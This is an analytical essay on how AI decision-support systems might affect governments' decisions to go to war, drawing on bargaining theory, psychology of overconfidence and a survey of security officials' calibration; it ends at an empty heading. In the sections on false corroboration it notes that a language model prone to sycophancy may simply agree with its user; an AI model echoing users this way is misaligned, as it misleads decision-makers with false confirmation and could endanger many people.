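# AI decision support, overconfidence and the decision to go to war

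## Wars begun by mistake, and the systems that now advise on them

Leaders who start wars often expect to win quickly and with few losses, and many turn out to be wrong. Historians and political scientists have long disagreed about how such errors arise and how much of war they explain. Machine-learning software can now produce estimates of what a rival state will do next, compare two armed forces or rank a government's options, and some scholars expect governments to consult it when they decide whether to fight. If leaders go to war because they misjudge their chances, a timely and accurate estimate might keep some of them at peace, but an inaccurate one that they trust could lead them into war.

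### Why states fight when fighting costs both sides

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so whatever terms it ends on, both governments would have done better to accept those terms at the start. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) makes this its central puzzle. It shows that if two states know that fighting brings such losses, have no taste for gambling and can divide the thing in dispute, there is always a set of settlements, called the bargaining range, that both prefer to war. An explanation of why a government fought therefore has to show what kept it from getting most of its expected gain by negotiation, as well as why it expected to gain more than it would lose.

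Fearon's main explanation for war between rational states starts from private information, meaning what a government knows about its army, its plans and its willingness to fight that its rival cannot see. A government that wants better terms also has a reason to exaggerate its strength and resolve, or sometimes to conceal them. Its rival knows this and discounts what it hears, so an honest warning and a bluff sound alike. To make a warning credible, a government has to do something a bluffer would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising troops, and such steps can themselves bring war closer. Fearon accepts one other main route to war between rational states, in which both can see a fair bargain but one side would later have reason to break it.

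He illustrates the part about secrets with the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Those estimates cannot both be right, a condition known as mutual optimism. Much of the gap came from what only the Japanese knew. Their intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and their leaders understood how much a decade of reform had improved their largely untested army. Announcing this would have achieved nothing, because the Russians had no reason to believe it.

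The rival explanation is that leaders misjudge evidence that is open to them. Jervis (1988) warned that leaders may see a policy as safe when it is very dangerous, or may come to believe that war is inevitable and that striking first is the only way to limit the damage. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and he attributed the disagreement to national moods, patriotic fervour and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Dominic Johnson's book *Overconfidence and War* (2004) traces the same error to a general human tendency to overrate oneself.

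Theorists still disagree about whether mutual optimism can cause a war between fully rational states. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2010) challenges a proof by Fey and Ramsay that it cannot in one class of bargaining models. Fearon read Blainey as describing irrationality. He reasoned that two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so when rational governments disagree about who would win, at least one must know something the other does not.

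Kirshner (2023), in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, rejects that premise. He argues that thoughtful experts who study identical evidence routinely reach different conclusions because they hold different theories of how the world works. He adds that the bargaining account treats war as a matter of risk, where the odds are known as they are with dice, but that war involves uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds. On his view, two governments could open their archives to each other and both still expect to win.

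Kirshner and Fearon disagree less about the facts than Kirshner's tone suggests. Fearon calls it "entirely plausible" that analysts with the same information would reach different conclusions about a complicated war. He sets this possibility aside because he wants to know what strict rationality allows, and he classes it as bounded rationality, meaning reasoning by people with a limited capacity to handle complexity. Evidence that leaders misjudge their chances is therefore relevant to how many wars his theory covers, but it doesn't refute the theory.

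Germany in July 1914 gives some support to both explanations. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the German foreign ministry, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. According to Fearon, German leaders discounted the warning because they knew that a Russia unwilling to fight would have said much the same thing. This fits the private-information explanation.

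It fits less well with what the Germans expected from the war itself. Under the Schlieffen Plan, their army would defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, attributes the plan to overconfidence that grew out of Germany's excellent railways and industrial base. The German staff had access to much of the evidence about how fast an army could march through France, and had every reason to study it. The commentary also lists Korea, Vietnam, Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022 as wars begun in the hope of an easy victory. The list is suggestive, but it includes only wars that happened and went badly. It leaves out leaders who were just as hopeful but never attacked, so it can't show how much overconfidence raises the chance of war.

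Scholars also disagree about recent, better-documented cases. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, concluded that private information was not an important obstacle to a deal before the Iraq War of 2003, and that Washington and Baghdad had each formed "self-deluding beliefs". Debs and Monteiro, in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, replied that a theory with rational actors can explain the war, while granting that their account is incomplete. Who is right about such cases affects what AI advice could do. If the obstacle is a well-kept secret, better analysis helps only insofar as it uncovers the secret. If leaders misread the evidence they have, an AI system's reading of it could correct them or reinforce their existing beliefs.

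### What the systems produce

An AI decision-support system is software that gives predictions, assessments or recommendations to a human, who makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand as elaborate decision trees. Such systems now learn patterns from large amounts of data, including images, intercepted messages and radar, and developers advertise language models (programs that generate text) as a way to draft briefings from the results.

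The resort to force is a state's decision to start or join a war, as distinct from decisions made during it. Three kinds of AI output could influence that decision.

- **Forecasts of an adversary's action.** An official might ask how likely a neighbour's army is to cross the border in the next thirty days. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, cite reports that a security consultancy and contractors working with US special forces have tested tools of this type.
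- **Assessments of the military balance.** These cover who would win, how long it would take and at what cost.
- **Recommended courses of action.** Here the system generates options, such as sanctions, mobilisation or a strike, and ranks them.

Forecasts, assessments and recommendations differ in how easily anyone can find out that they were wrong. A thirty-day forecast about a border can be checked when the thirty days are over, and a long run of such forecasts gives the system a track record. Only a war tests an assessment of the military balance, so a leader who stays at peace because the assessment was gloomy never learns whether it was sound. A recommendation is harder still to check because it includes a judgment about what is worth fighting for, and no later event can show that judgment to be correct.

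Most public argument about military AI concerns software that recommends targets in a war already under way, such as the systems Israel has used in Gaza, rather than software that advises on whether to go to war. The two uses come under different bodies of law, since international humanitarian law governs how states fight and the United Nations Charter governs whether they may fight at all. The statistical problems also differ, because a targeting system handles many broadly similar cases, while decisions to go to war are rare and each has its own circumstances. Wood and colleagues argue in general terms that a criticism of one type of military system need not hold for another. That applies here, since the error rate in target selection, whether high or low, would be little evidence of how accurate forecasts of invasion are.

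Governments have given much less attention to AI advice on starting wars than to the use of AI in fighting them. Erskine and Miller point out that the political declaration on military AI that 51 countries signed in 2023 deals with weapons and the law on the conduct of war. A non-binding document that 61 states supported the following year goes a little further, listing miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks.

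It is unclear how soon any of this will matter. Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for AI in decisions on war "imminent and inevitable", but admit that the claim is speculative. They infer it from AI's spread through other fields, states' wish to keep up with their rivals and the defence partnerships that technology companies have signed. They distinguish decision support from automated self-defence, in which a machine starts the fighting on its own, for instance by responding to a cyberattack. This raises a separate problem, because no human reviews the machine's decision before it acts.

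Some scholars are hopeful about AI decision support. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis notice that an adversary may be acting out of fear. Their argument appears in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), a collection of policy briefs from a project for the Australian government. They rely on theory and thought experiments about past crises such as the Cuban missile crisis, so they show only that such help is possible. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) considers two tests from the ethics of war, whether force has a reasonable prospect of success and how likely it is to escalate. He says these tests look better suited to a machine's probabilities than any other part of that tradition, but he still doubts that the optimism is justified.

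### Trust and error

Arguments about such systems lean on a few terms from psychology that everyday speech tends to blur.

Overconfidence means being more certain of a judgment than its accuracy warrants. An overconfident leader can be pessimistic. For example, a leader who is 95 per cent certain that the enemy is about to attack, on evidence that supports only 40 per cent, may order the first strike that Jervis worried about.

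Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days to which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Judging this takes many forecasts, because a single wet afternoon is almost no evidence. Good calibration is also not enough. If it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who says "20 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

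Automation bias has two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's output despite evidence that should lead them to reject it, as when a driver obeys the satnav and turns past a road-closed sign. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when a writer overlooks "form" typed for "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. In a crisis, a government might make the first error by ordering a strike on a machine's warning while diplomats on the spot report nothing unusual, and the second by failing to examine a mobilisation because no alert came.

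Erskine's report defines automation bias more loosely, as a tendency to accept computer-generated outputs without question. This definition includes cases where acceptance does no harm, since people are usually right to accept the output of a reliable machine. Researchers who count all agreement as bias will therefore overcount bias. Agreement is a problem when people keep agreeing despite having good reason to stop.

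The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. A commuter whose route planner once sent her into a traffic jam goes back to her usual road, though it has been slower over the year. A minister might likewise dismiss a sound estimate that an invasion would fail. One leader can show both failings. If he accepts the machine's output when it suits him and finds fault with it when it doesn't, he will learn nothing from it.

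AI advice could make wars of misjudgment rarer or more common, depending on two things that researchers can test. The first is whether decision-makers trust the systems too much. Experimenters can give people advice of known quality and measure whether they shift their judgments towards it more than its record justifies. The second is whether the systems err in the same direction as their users. Researchers can check this by asking AI systems and officials the same questions and comparing both sets of answers with what happened.

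Whether a machine makes the same errors as its users matters as much as how far they trust it. Suppose a general staff overrates its chances of a quick victory. If the machine's errors are unrelated to the staff's, the two will often disagree, which is a reason to recheck both estimates. But if the machine learned from the staff's own reports, or tends to agree with whatever its user seems to think, it will probably overrate the same chances, and its agreement will look like independent confirmation. A leader who receives both estimates becomes more certain but no better informed, and could go to war because of them even if neither country had hidden anything from the other.

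## The theory of how a trusted estimate could bring on a war

An optimistic estimate can cause a war only if it leaves two governments so far apart that no settlement could satisfy both. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) calculates how far apart they must be, using a model simple enough to solve by hand.

### When no settlement is left

Two states, A and B, dispute a strip of land of length 1. A's capital is at one end and B's at the other, and A's share is the distance from its capital to the border. If they fight, the winner takes the whole strip, and both sides pay for the war, whoever wins.

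Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning, and war would cost each the equivalent of a tenth of the strip. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. A will refuse any share smaller than 0.4, and B will let A have up to 0.6 to avoid war. Every border between 0.4 and 0.6, the bargaining range, leaves both better off than war. The width of this range is the sum of the two sides' costs. Even a state that is certain to lose has something to bargain with, because conquering it would still cost the winner a tenth of the strip.

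All this assumes that both sides know the odds. In practice each has to estimate them. Call A's estimate of its own chance of winning *a*, and B's estimate of A's chance *b*. The war would cost A an amount *c* and B an amount *d*. A will take nothing less than *a* − *c*, and B will concede nothing more than *b* + *d*. If A's minimum is higher than B's maximum, no border suits both, and that happens when

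*a* − *b* > *c* + *d*

No settlement is possible once the gap between the two estimates is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. The accuracy of the estimates doesn't matter at this step. The two sides don't both have to expect victory either, as Fey and Ramsay point out in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). If A gives itself a 40 percent chance of winning and B gives A only 15 percent, the gap is 0.25. If fighting costs each side 0.1, no deal is acceptable to both, even though A thinks it would probably lose.

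Suppose two governments are mildly optimistic. A puts its chance of winning at 0.58, and B puts A's chance at 0.42 and its own at 0.58. Their estimates of A's chance differ by 0.16, which is less than the combined costs of war, 0.2, so a narrow range of settlements is still acceptable to both. Each government then consults an AI decision-support system that relies on its own staff's assumptions about morale, supply and the enemy's will to fight. Each system produces an estimate five percentage points more favourable to the government using it, and each leader adopts that estimate.

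Alternatively, both governments consult the same well-calibrated system, which estimates the probability at 0.5, and each averages that figure with its own estimate.

| | A's estimate | B's estimate of A's chance | Gap | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Each side's own system | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.47 | none |
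| Shared 0.5, half weight | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the cost of a war as a fraction of a province, but they show that small changes in the two estimates can be enough to make both sides prefer war. If the border stands at 0.5, both governments are content with it at first, but after each consults its own system, both would rather fight than keep it. Slantchev proves that when the two sides agree on the odds, at most one of them can prefer war to the existing border.

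### Counting one report twice

A system can add five points simply by repeating what its owner believes, if the leader takes the repetition for a second opinion.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival's army is weaker than it looks. An intelligence report then justifies raising this to 70 percent, or odds of 7 to 3. If an equally strong report comes from an unconnected source, Bayes's rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, to 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. A third such report would raise the probability to about 93 percent.

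The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent, so that a mistake in one does not carry over to the other. If the second "report" comes from a system that the staff built on the first report, or on the assumptions they used to interpret it, the system would give the same answer whether or not the rival's army was hollow. Its output therefore adds no evidence, and the right figure is still 70 percent. A leader who treats it as a separate source would raise the estimate to 84 percent because of false corroboration.

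A rise in A's confidence can be enough to rule out a settlement, even if neither government has hidden anything and A has learned no new fact. Suppose A would have a 75 percent chance of winning if B's army is hollow and a 25 percent chance if it is sound. If A is 70 percent confident that the army is hollow, its overall chance of winning is 60 percent. If A is 84 percent confident, its overall chance is 67 percent. If B puts A's chance at 42 percent, the gap between their estimates grows from 18 points to 25, which exceeds the 20-point limit set by the costs of war.

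Real systems will usually fall somewhere between a copy of the staff's views and a separate source. The overlap is hard to see from outside because the output has its own format and figures. Asking again doesn't help, since ten runs of one system can all agree for the same reason, and a language model prone to sycophancy may agree with whoever is asking. But if a system built on the staff's own assumptions still finds that the attack would probably fail, the staff should take that very seriously, because those assumptions favored success.

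### How machine output could feed or check four biases

The psychology of judgment suggests several reasons why leaders might accept an estimate that echoes their own views. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) describes four biases that could distort decisions about nuclear weapons: overconfidence, the planning fallacy, the illusion of validity and the prominence effect. McDermott worries most about leaders who face few institutional restraints, since they tend to choose advisers for loyalty. Her account also applies to conventional war, where the biases distort different terms of the bargaining condition.

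Overconfidence raises a government's estimate of its chances of winning a war. McDermott explains that people think of reasons why they are right more easily than reasons why they are wrong, and that overconfident people neglect base rates. Feedback is also scarce, since few leaders decide on war often enough to learn from the results. She cites experiments with simulated wargames in which more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

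A staff that asks a language model to make the case for its plan feeds this bias, because the model will quickly supply plenty of reasons. The staff could also ask why the plan might fail, or how often similar attacks have succeeded. McDermott recommends that human advisers consider why a plan might fail and that one be appointed devil's advocate, but she admits that leaders can sideline a dissenter. President Carter held the decisive meetings on the 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran when Cyrus Vance, his Secretary of State and an opponent of the mission, could not attend. Software would be even easier to exclude than a human adviser, although it has no career to risk by disagreeing.

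The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take and what they will cost. People make this error much less about other people's projects, apparently because they judge their own by the plan and not by how similar projects went. McDermott's example is Vladimir Putin, who expected to win in Ukraine in three days. In the bargaining condition, this bias lowers the costs each side expects. The earlier estimates of 0.58 and 0.42 left room for a deal when each side expected a cost of 0.1. If each now expects a short war at a cost of 0.05, the costs add up to 0.1, which is less than the gap of 0.16 between the estimates. That leaves no room for a deal, although neither side has changed its mind about who would win.

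A simulation will reproduce this error if the staff feeds it the plan's timetable. The remedy is for the system to set the plan aside and report how long comparable campaigns lasted. McDermott also mentions evidence that people plan more realistically when they "unpack" a large task into its parts. Software could easily do this for an invasion, including details such as fuel and bridges.

The illusion of validity comes closest to false corroboration. People overestimate how well they can predict an outcome when the data fit a coherent story, even after someone has explained why their judgment is unreliable. Employers, for example, keep trusting job interviews. McDermott describes a study by the psychologist Scott Plous in which people rated a nuclear war that began with a Soviet-NATO conflict as more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, which is impossible because the second includes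 the first.

Language models write fluent, consistent accounts from weak evidence as readily as from strong evidence, so they can easily produce this illusion. McDermott proposes remedies for the other three biases but none for this one. The illusion persists even when people are warned about it, so a printed caution on an AI assessment would probably do little. A programmer could guard against part of the illusion with a rule that rejects any set of probabilities in which a part exceeds the whole. A system could also list the sources that its conclusion shares with the staff's own paper.

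The prominence effect is people's tendency, when they have to justify a choice, to fall back on the value that ranks highest, usually their own side's security, and stop weighing the harm the choice does. A system that ranks a government's options by how far each reduces a threat will reinforce that tendency. Giving expected deaths and likely retaliation as much space as threat reduction would work against it. McDermott suggests that leaders should have to answer set questions, such as "What are your critical values?", before they can authorise a nuclear launch. She compares this to the checklists that reduced deaths in hospitals.

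Her own view of AI is mostly negative. She argues that it "simply replicates human errors at scale", although she thinks it could be useful in training leaders through simulated crises. The first claim goes further than her evidence, which concerns machines that picked up sexist content and stereotypes, not machines that assessed armies. Even if AI does reproduce the typical errors of the people who wrote its training data, it need not share the particular error of the leader who consults it, so advice of merely average quality could still restrain a reckless ruler.

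### Whether rational leaders would see through it

The gap condition treats each side's estimate as fixed. But a leader learns something when she finds that her rival is also willing to fight, because the rival presumably has reasons. Fey and Ramsay base their argument against mutual optimism on this point.

The theory starts from a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll one die, see only their own roll, and decide at the same time whether to bet on having the higher number. If both bet, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each pays a fee of less than 1/6. Suppose Alice rolls a 4. Against a random roll she would win three times in six and lose twice, so the bet looks worth taking. But Bob will reason the same way and bet only on a 4 or better, and a 4 cannot beat any of those rolls. So Alice should bet only on a 5 or a 6. Bob can work that out too, which makes a 5 a bad roll to bet on.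 Once both would bet only on a 6, the best either can do is tie and pay the fee, so neither ever bets.

Their theorem applies the same reasoning to war. They assume that both sides have the same prior, meaning the same beliefs before either receives private information. War breaks out only if both refuse to settle, and both know when it is about to happen. On average across all the situations in which war would break out, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 1, and so must their shares from a settlement. For both to prefer war, each side's chance would have to exceed its share by at least its costs. The two chances would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

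Fey and Ramsay extend the result to some leaders who are less than fully rational. It still holds if leaders ignore unpleasant news or don't notice that an expected warning never came. It can fail if a leader rules out what is actually true.

The proof doesn't cover a leader who counts one report twice. Fey and Ramsay allow leaders to take in too little information, but assume that they correctly weigh whatever they take in. Counting a report twice, or false corroboration, is the opposite mistake, because the leader draws more from the evidence than it contains.

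Slantchev and Tarar's more basic objection is to the game itself. In Fey and Ramsay's version, either side can stop a war by choosing to negotiate, and the other has to accept the result. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and war would cost each a quarter of the prize, so that fighting is worth 0.25 to both. Negotiation would give one state 0.8 and its rival 0.2. The rival would do better by fighting, but it can't start a war because its opponent chooses to negotiate. Both sides have full information in this example, so neither information nor optimism explains the peace. Fey and Ramsay anticipate this objection, saying they chose the assumption on purpose to create a setting in which only optimism could cause a war. They don't claim that every crisis works that way.

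Slantchev and Tarar prefer the standard model of a crisis, in which state A makes an offer and state B accepts it or fights. Suppose B is unhappy with the border and knows how strong its army is, but A doesn't. A strong B would win a war half the time and a weak B 45 percent of the time, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A strong B will accept a share of at least 0.4, and a weak B will accept at least 0.35. If A offers 0.4, peace is certain. If A offers 0.35, it keeps an extra 0.05 when B is weak but goes to war when B is strong. The low offer is better for A only if A is more than 80 percent sure that B is weak.

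That threshold falls between the two figures in the double-counting example. A government that is 70 percent sure makes the safe offer. If it has counted the same report twice and is 84 percent sure, it makes the low one. It thinks it is accepting a 16 percent risk of war, but on the evidence it has, the risk is 30 percent.

War occurs in this model exactly when A is optimistic and B is strong, a combination Slantchev and Tarar call mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that in games where either side can choose to fight, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. The dispute is partly about the label, because in the simplest version of the offer model only A is uncertain, and B's "optimism" is just its knowledge that it is strong. Both pairs accept that a wrong belief about a rival can lead a government to make an offer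 the rival rejects, and that war can follow.

They disagree more deeply about what happens after B rejects A's offer. Fey and Ramsay say that A now knows B is strong and would like to improve its offer, so a telephone line between the capitals should prevent war. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if A could always reopen talks to prevent an attack, it would never have a reason to concede anything. They add that when B could be weak, fairly strong or very strong, A may still be optimistic after the refusal and make another offer that is too low.

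A trusted machine would weaken Fey and Ramsay's side of this dispute, because their argument assumes that A learns something from B's refusal. Slantchev and Tarar describe a less rational leader who is sure of his superiority and thinks his rival can't see it, so nothing she does will change his mind. A leader who trusts his system can easily think this way by attributing B's confidence to worse software. McDermott sees a similar danger when both sides believe their technology is superior, since one of them has to be wrong.

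Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that differing priors can also make war possible again in their own framework. If two governments start from different beliefs that no private information explains, some pairs of beliefs may produce a war. They prove that a model of this kind is equivalent to one in which the sides share a prior but process information badly, and they say the choice between the two is largely a matter of taste. They prefer the second because the first doesn't explain where the differences in priors come from. AI systems could supply an explanation, since developers in two countries who choose different historical data and different assumptions about what wins wars have in effect written two priors into software. Two leaders who each rely on their own country's system will then start from different beliefs.

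### Why opening the archives would not close the gap

In Fearon's account, sharing secrets would remove the main obstacle to a peaceful settlement if each side could believe the other. It would not help much when the two sides disagree because they interpret the evidence differently.

Suppose A and B exchange every file on their forces and plans. A's analysts load both sets into a system whose developers assumed that stocks of artillery shells decide wars, while B's analysts load them into one whose developers gave most weight to morale. The estimates can still come out at 0.63 and 0.37, and there is still no deal. To close the gap, the governments would have to show each other how their systems get from the files to a number, and then agree on which method is right. Major wars are too rare, and too unlike one another, to settle that question quickly.

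Revealing the method is also dangerous. If B knows what A's system treats as signs of weakness, B can hide them, or stage signs of strength whenever it wants A to back down. The incentive to misrepresent that Fearon found in what states say about their armies would then also apply to what they say about their models.

A shared model would narrow the gap more than shared files would. If both governments give the same weight to the same estimate, the gap shrinks in proportion to that weight. Half weight halves it, which is how 0.16 became 0.08 in the table. The shared estimate does not have to be right. Suppose it puts A's chance of winning at 0.7 when the truth is 0.5. At half weight A moves to 0.64 and B to 0.56, so the gap is again 0.08 and a deal exists, though B would get a worse border than it should.

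Both governments have to trust the model, though. If A gives it half weight and B ignores it, the estimates are 0.64 and 0.42, a gap of 0.22, and the deal is lost. A government in a crisis seems unlikely to rely on a system from the rival's country, or on one that the rival also supplies with data. Two governments might come to use similar commercial models without planning to, but each would still add its own classified reports and instructions, which would bring back many of the differences.

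Two sides can agree on the odds and still go to war. Suppose they are disputing a strip of land, and both believe that whoever attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning it. If war costs each side the equivalent of 10 percent of the strip's value, attacking first is worth 55 percent of the strip to either side. No border can give both sides that much, so each has a reason to attack before the other does. Fearon's other main explanation for war, that a government can't trust its rival to keep a bargain, includes cases like this.

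### When better estimates would lower the risk

The bargaining model also supports the case for AI advice. States that know the odds can find a settlement, so a tool that brought both governments closer to the true odds should make war less likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) applies a version of this view to nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks some warnings about AI assume that armed forces will act carelessly, when they want equipment that works, test it strictly and are often slow to adopt anything new.

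Horowitz does not claim that the benefit is automatic. He argues that many technologies go through an early "hype period", when people think they work better than they do and stop looking for errors. Later the technology may improve faster than its reputation, which leaves a "trust gap". The safe condition, which he calls calibration, is a match between what users expect of a system and what it can do. Calibration here describes the users' trust, not the system's probabilities. He admits that there is only "nascent evidence, at best" on how armed forces will bring AI into nuclear systems.

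His point about testing is strongest for tasks that repeat. Engineers can try a missile-detection program on thousands of simulated launches, though, as he says, they have no large set of real attacks to check it against. They can't run equivalent tests for a particular invasion, so hype about an AI adviser could last longer than hype about a sensor.

AI can also make leaders optimistic without giving any advice, if they think that having it will win them the war. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects that a country that built a machine with general human-level intelligence would make real but limited military gains. An enemy would adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have adapted to drones, and even a perfect planner could only identify the plan with the best odds. He points to Germany's attack on France in 1940, which succeeded but could have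 ended with the attacking army cut off if French and British generals had recognised the plan sooner. He thinks military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe inflated claims about it. In the bargaining condition, such a belief raises a government's estimate of its own chances, just as an overoptimistic forecast would.

Syed Ali Abbas, in a commentary for the Islamabad think tank CISS, argues that precision itself is dangerous. Leaders hold back partly because they can't tell how a war would go, he says, and a system that turns confusion into rankings and percentages may remove that restraint without reducing the uncertainty. This is an argument rather than a finding. The effect can't arise in Slantchev's model, because governments there care only about the average result, so a vague 50 percent and an exact 50 percent are worth the same to them.

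Real leaders may well dislike not knowing. Suppose that dread of the unknown accounts for 0.04 of each side's cost of 0.1. A system that seems to dispel this dread cuts the combined cost from 0.2 to 0.12. The original gap of 0.16 between the two sides' estimates is then too wide for a deal, even if the system has changed neither estimate.

So a more accurate system lowers the risk only if leaders don't trust it too far, its errors don't repeat theirs, and it reaches the right government. Suppose A and B both put A's chance of winning at 0.3 when it is really 0.6. Because they agree, they have a deal. If A alone then acquires an excellent system and learns the true figure, their estimates differ by 0.3 and the deal is gone. To restore it, A would have to convince B that its new estimate is not a bluff, which is the difficulty Japan faced with Russia in 1904.

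## How well security officials judge uncertainty without a machine

In the bargaining model, an AI system affects the risk of war by changing the estimates a government would otherwise make on its own. How much good or harm it can do therefore depends on how accurate officials are without it. Researchers have found this accuracy hard to measure because the events that matter are rare, officials seldom put numbers on their judgments, and governments keep the most important judgments secret.

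### A test for nearly two thousand officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, avoided these problems by giving officials a test. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed students at the US National War College, its Canadian counterpart, NATO's defence college and Norway's school for military intelligence. The 1,894 officials, from more than forty NATO allies and partners, made 63,130 judgments. Almost three quarters were serving military officers, many at the career stage when officers become colonels. The rest were civilians, including staff from foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. In most classes more than 90 percent of students took part, so the results don't come only from officials who like surveys.

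Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned facts that Friedman could check at once, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A smaller number were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The officials were badly overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time (58 percent in the article's introduction). When they were certain, answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen classes were overconfident, and civilians did no better than officers.

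Friedman compares security officials with ordinary people from two groups. The first group was recruited from the public for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. The second was 775 online workers who took the same survey as one of the War College classes.

| Chance given | True, security officials | True, Good Judgment Project | True, online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 55 percent | 75 percent | 55 percent |
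| 95 percent | 62 percent | 85 percent | 55 percent |

The tournament participants answered different questions, so their better figures may partly reflect easier questions. The comparison with the online workers is fairer, and it shows little advantage from the officials' careers.

Officials were also overconfident when Friedman had some of them answer in the vocabulary of US intelligence reports. The statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. The officials were even more overconfident on the 2,546 forecasts than on the facts, though he cautions that the forecasts may have been harder.

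### What the scores mean

Friedman graded each person with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a statement a 75 percent chance of being true scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 if it is true and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it is false. Anyone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.250, because the error is always one half. Picking a whole number between 0 and 100 at random scores 0.335 on average.

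The average official scored 0.280. Sixty-eight percent scored worse than 0.250, the score for answering "50 percent" every time, and 16 percent would have done better guessing at random.

On average, the officials gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit. Only 57 percent of the statements they rated at 90 percent were true. Their Brier score on those statements, where lower is better, is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. If they had answered 57 percent, they would have scored 0.245. The score squares each error, so confident mistakes raise it sharply, and the officials made many of them. 96 percent of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain of every answer.

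The average official is a low bar for an AI system. A program that answered "50 percent" to every question would have outscored about two thirds of the officials tested, though its answers would not help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones. A useful test would compare AI systems with officials who already recognize how little they know.

### A lean towards yes

The officials also seemed more prone to believe false statements than to doubt true ones. Statements they rated 90 percent likely to be true were true 33 percentage points less often than that, while statements they rated 10 percent likely were true 22 points more often.

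Friedman's wording of the questions could have caused that, so he ran an experiment to check. He might ask half of a class whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less to allow for a tie. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110 percent, and it was above 100 for 244. Friedman suggests that people can more easily imagine how something might be true than how it might be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever they are asked to consider.

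He connects this with mutual optimism, and the model from the previous section gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose each side's staff estimate their own side's chance of winning, and the two estimates add up to 110 percent. The two sides' estimates of A's chance then differ by 0.10. With combined war costs of 0.2, a deal still exists, but the bargaining range is half as wide as it would be if they agreed. Each government only has to ask about its own chance of winning for this to happen, even without secret information or national pride. Applying the survey results to war plans is a guess, and nobody has measured the effect there.

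Friedman proposes that analysts assess several possibilities together rather than one at a time. In 2002 US analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but Iraq was using them for conventional rockets. Friedman thinks that focusing on the chances of a nuclear programme may have made this mistake more likely, and that analysts should have weighed centrifuges, rockets and other uses side by side.

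### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested whether officials could do better. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading a short explanation of how overconfident earlier classes had been. It included a chart of those classes' results and told officials that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Those who read it scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who had not, where lower is better. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

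About 91 percent of the improvement came from the officials being less certain. Even so, their score of 0.274 was worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50 percent to every question. Each official took only one survey, a few minutes after the training, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last a week, let alone until the next crisis.

Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat the chance as closer to 60 percent than 90, and to discount other people's advice in the same way. Discounting that advice would be a mistake if the people giving it were already too cautious, as some seem to be.

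### What the archives hold

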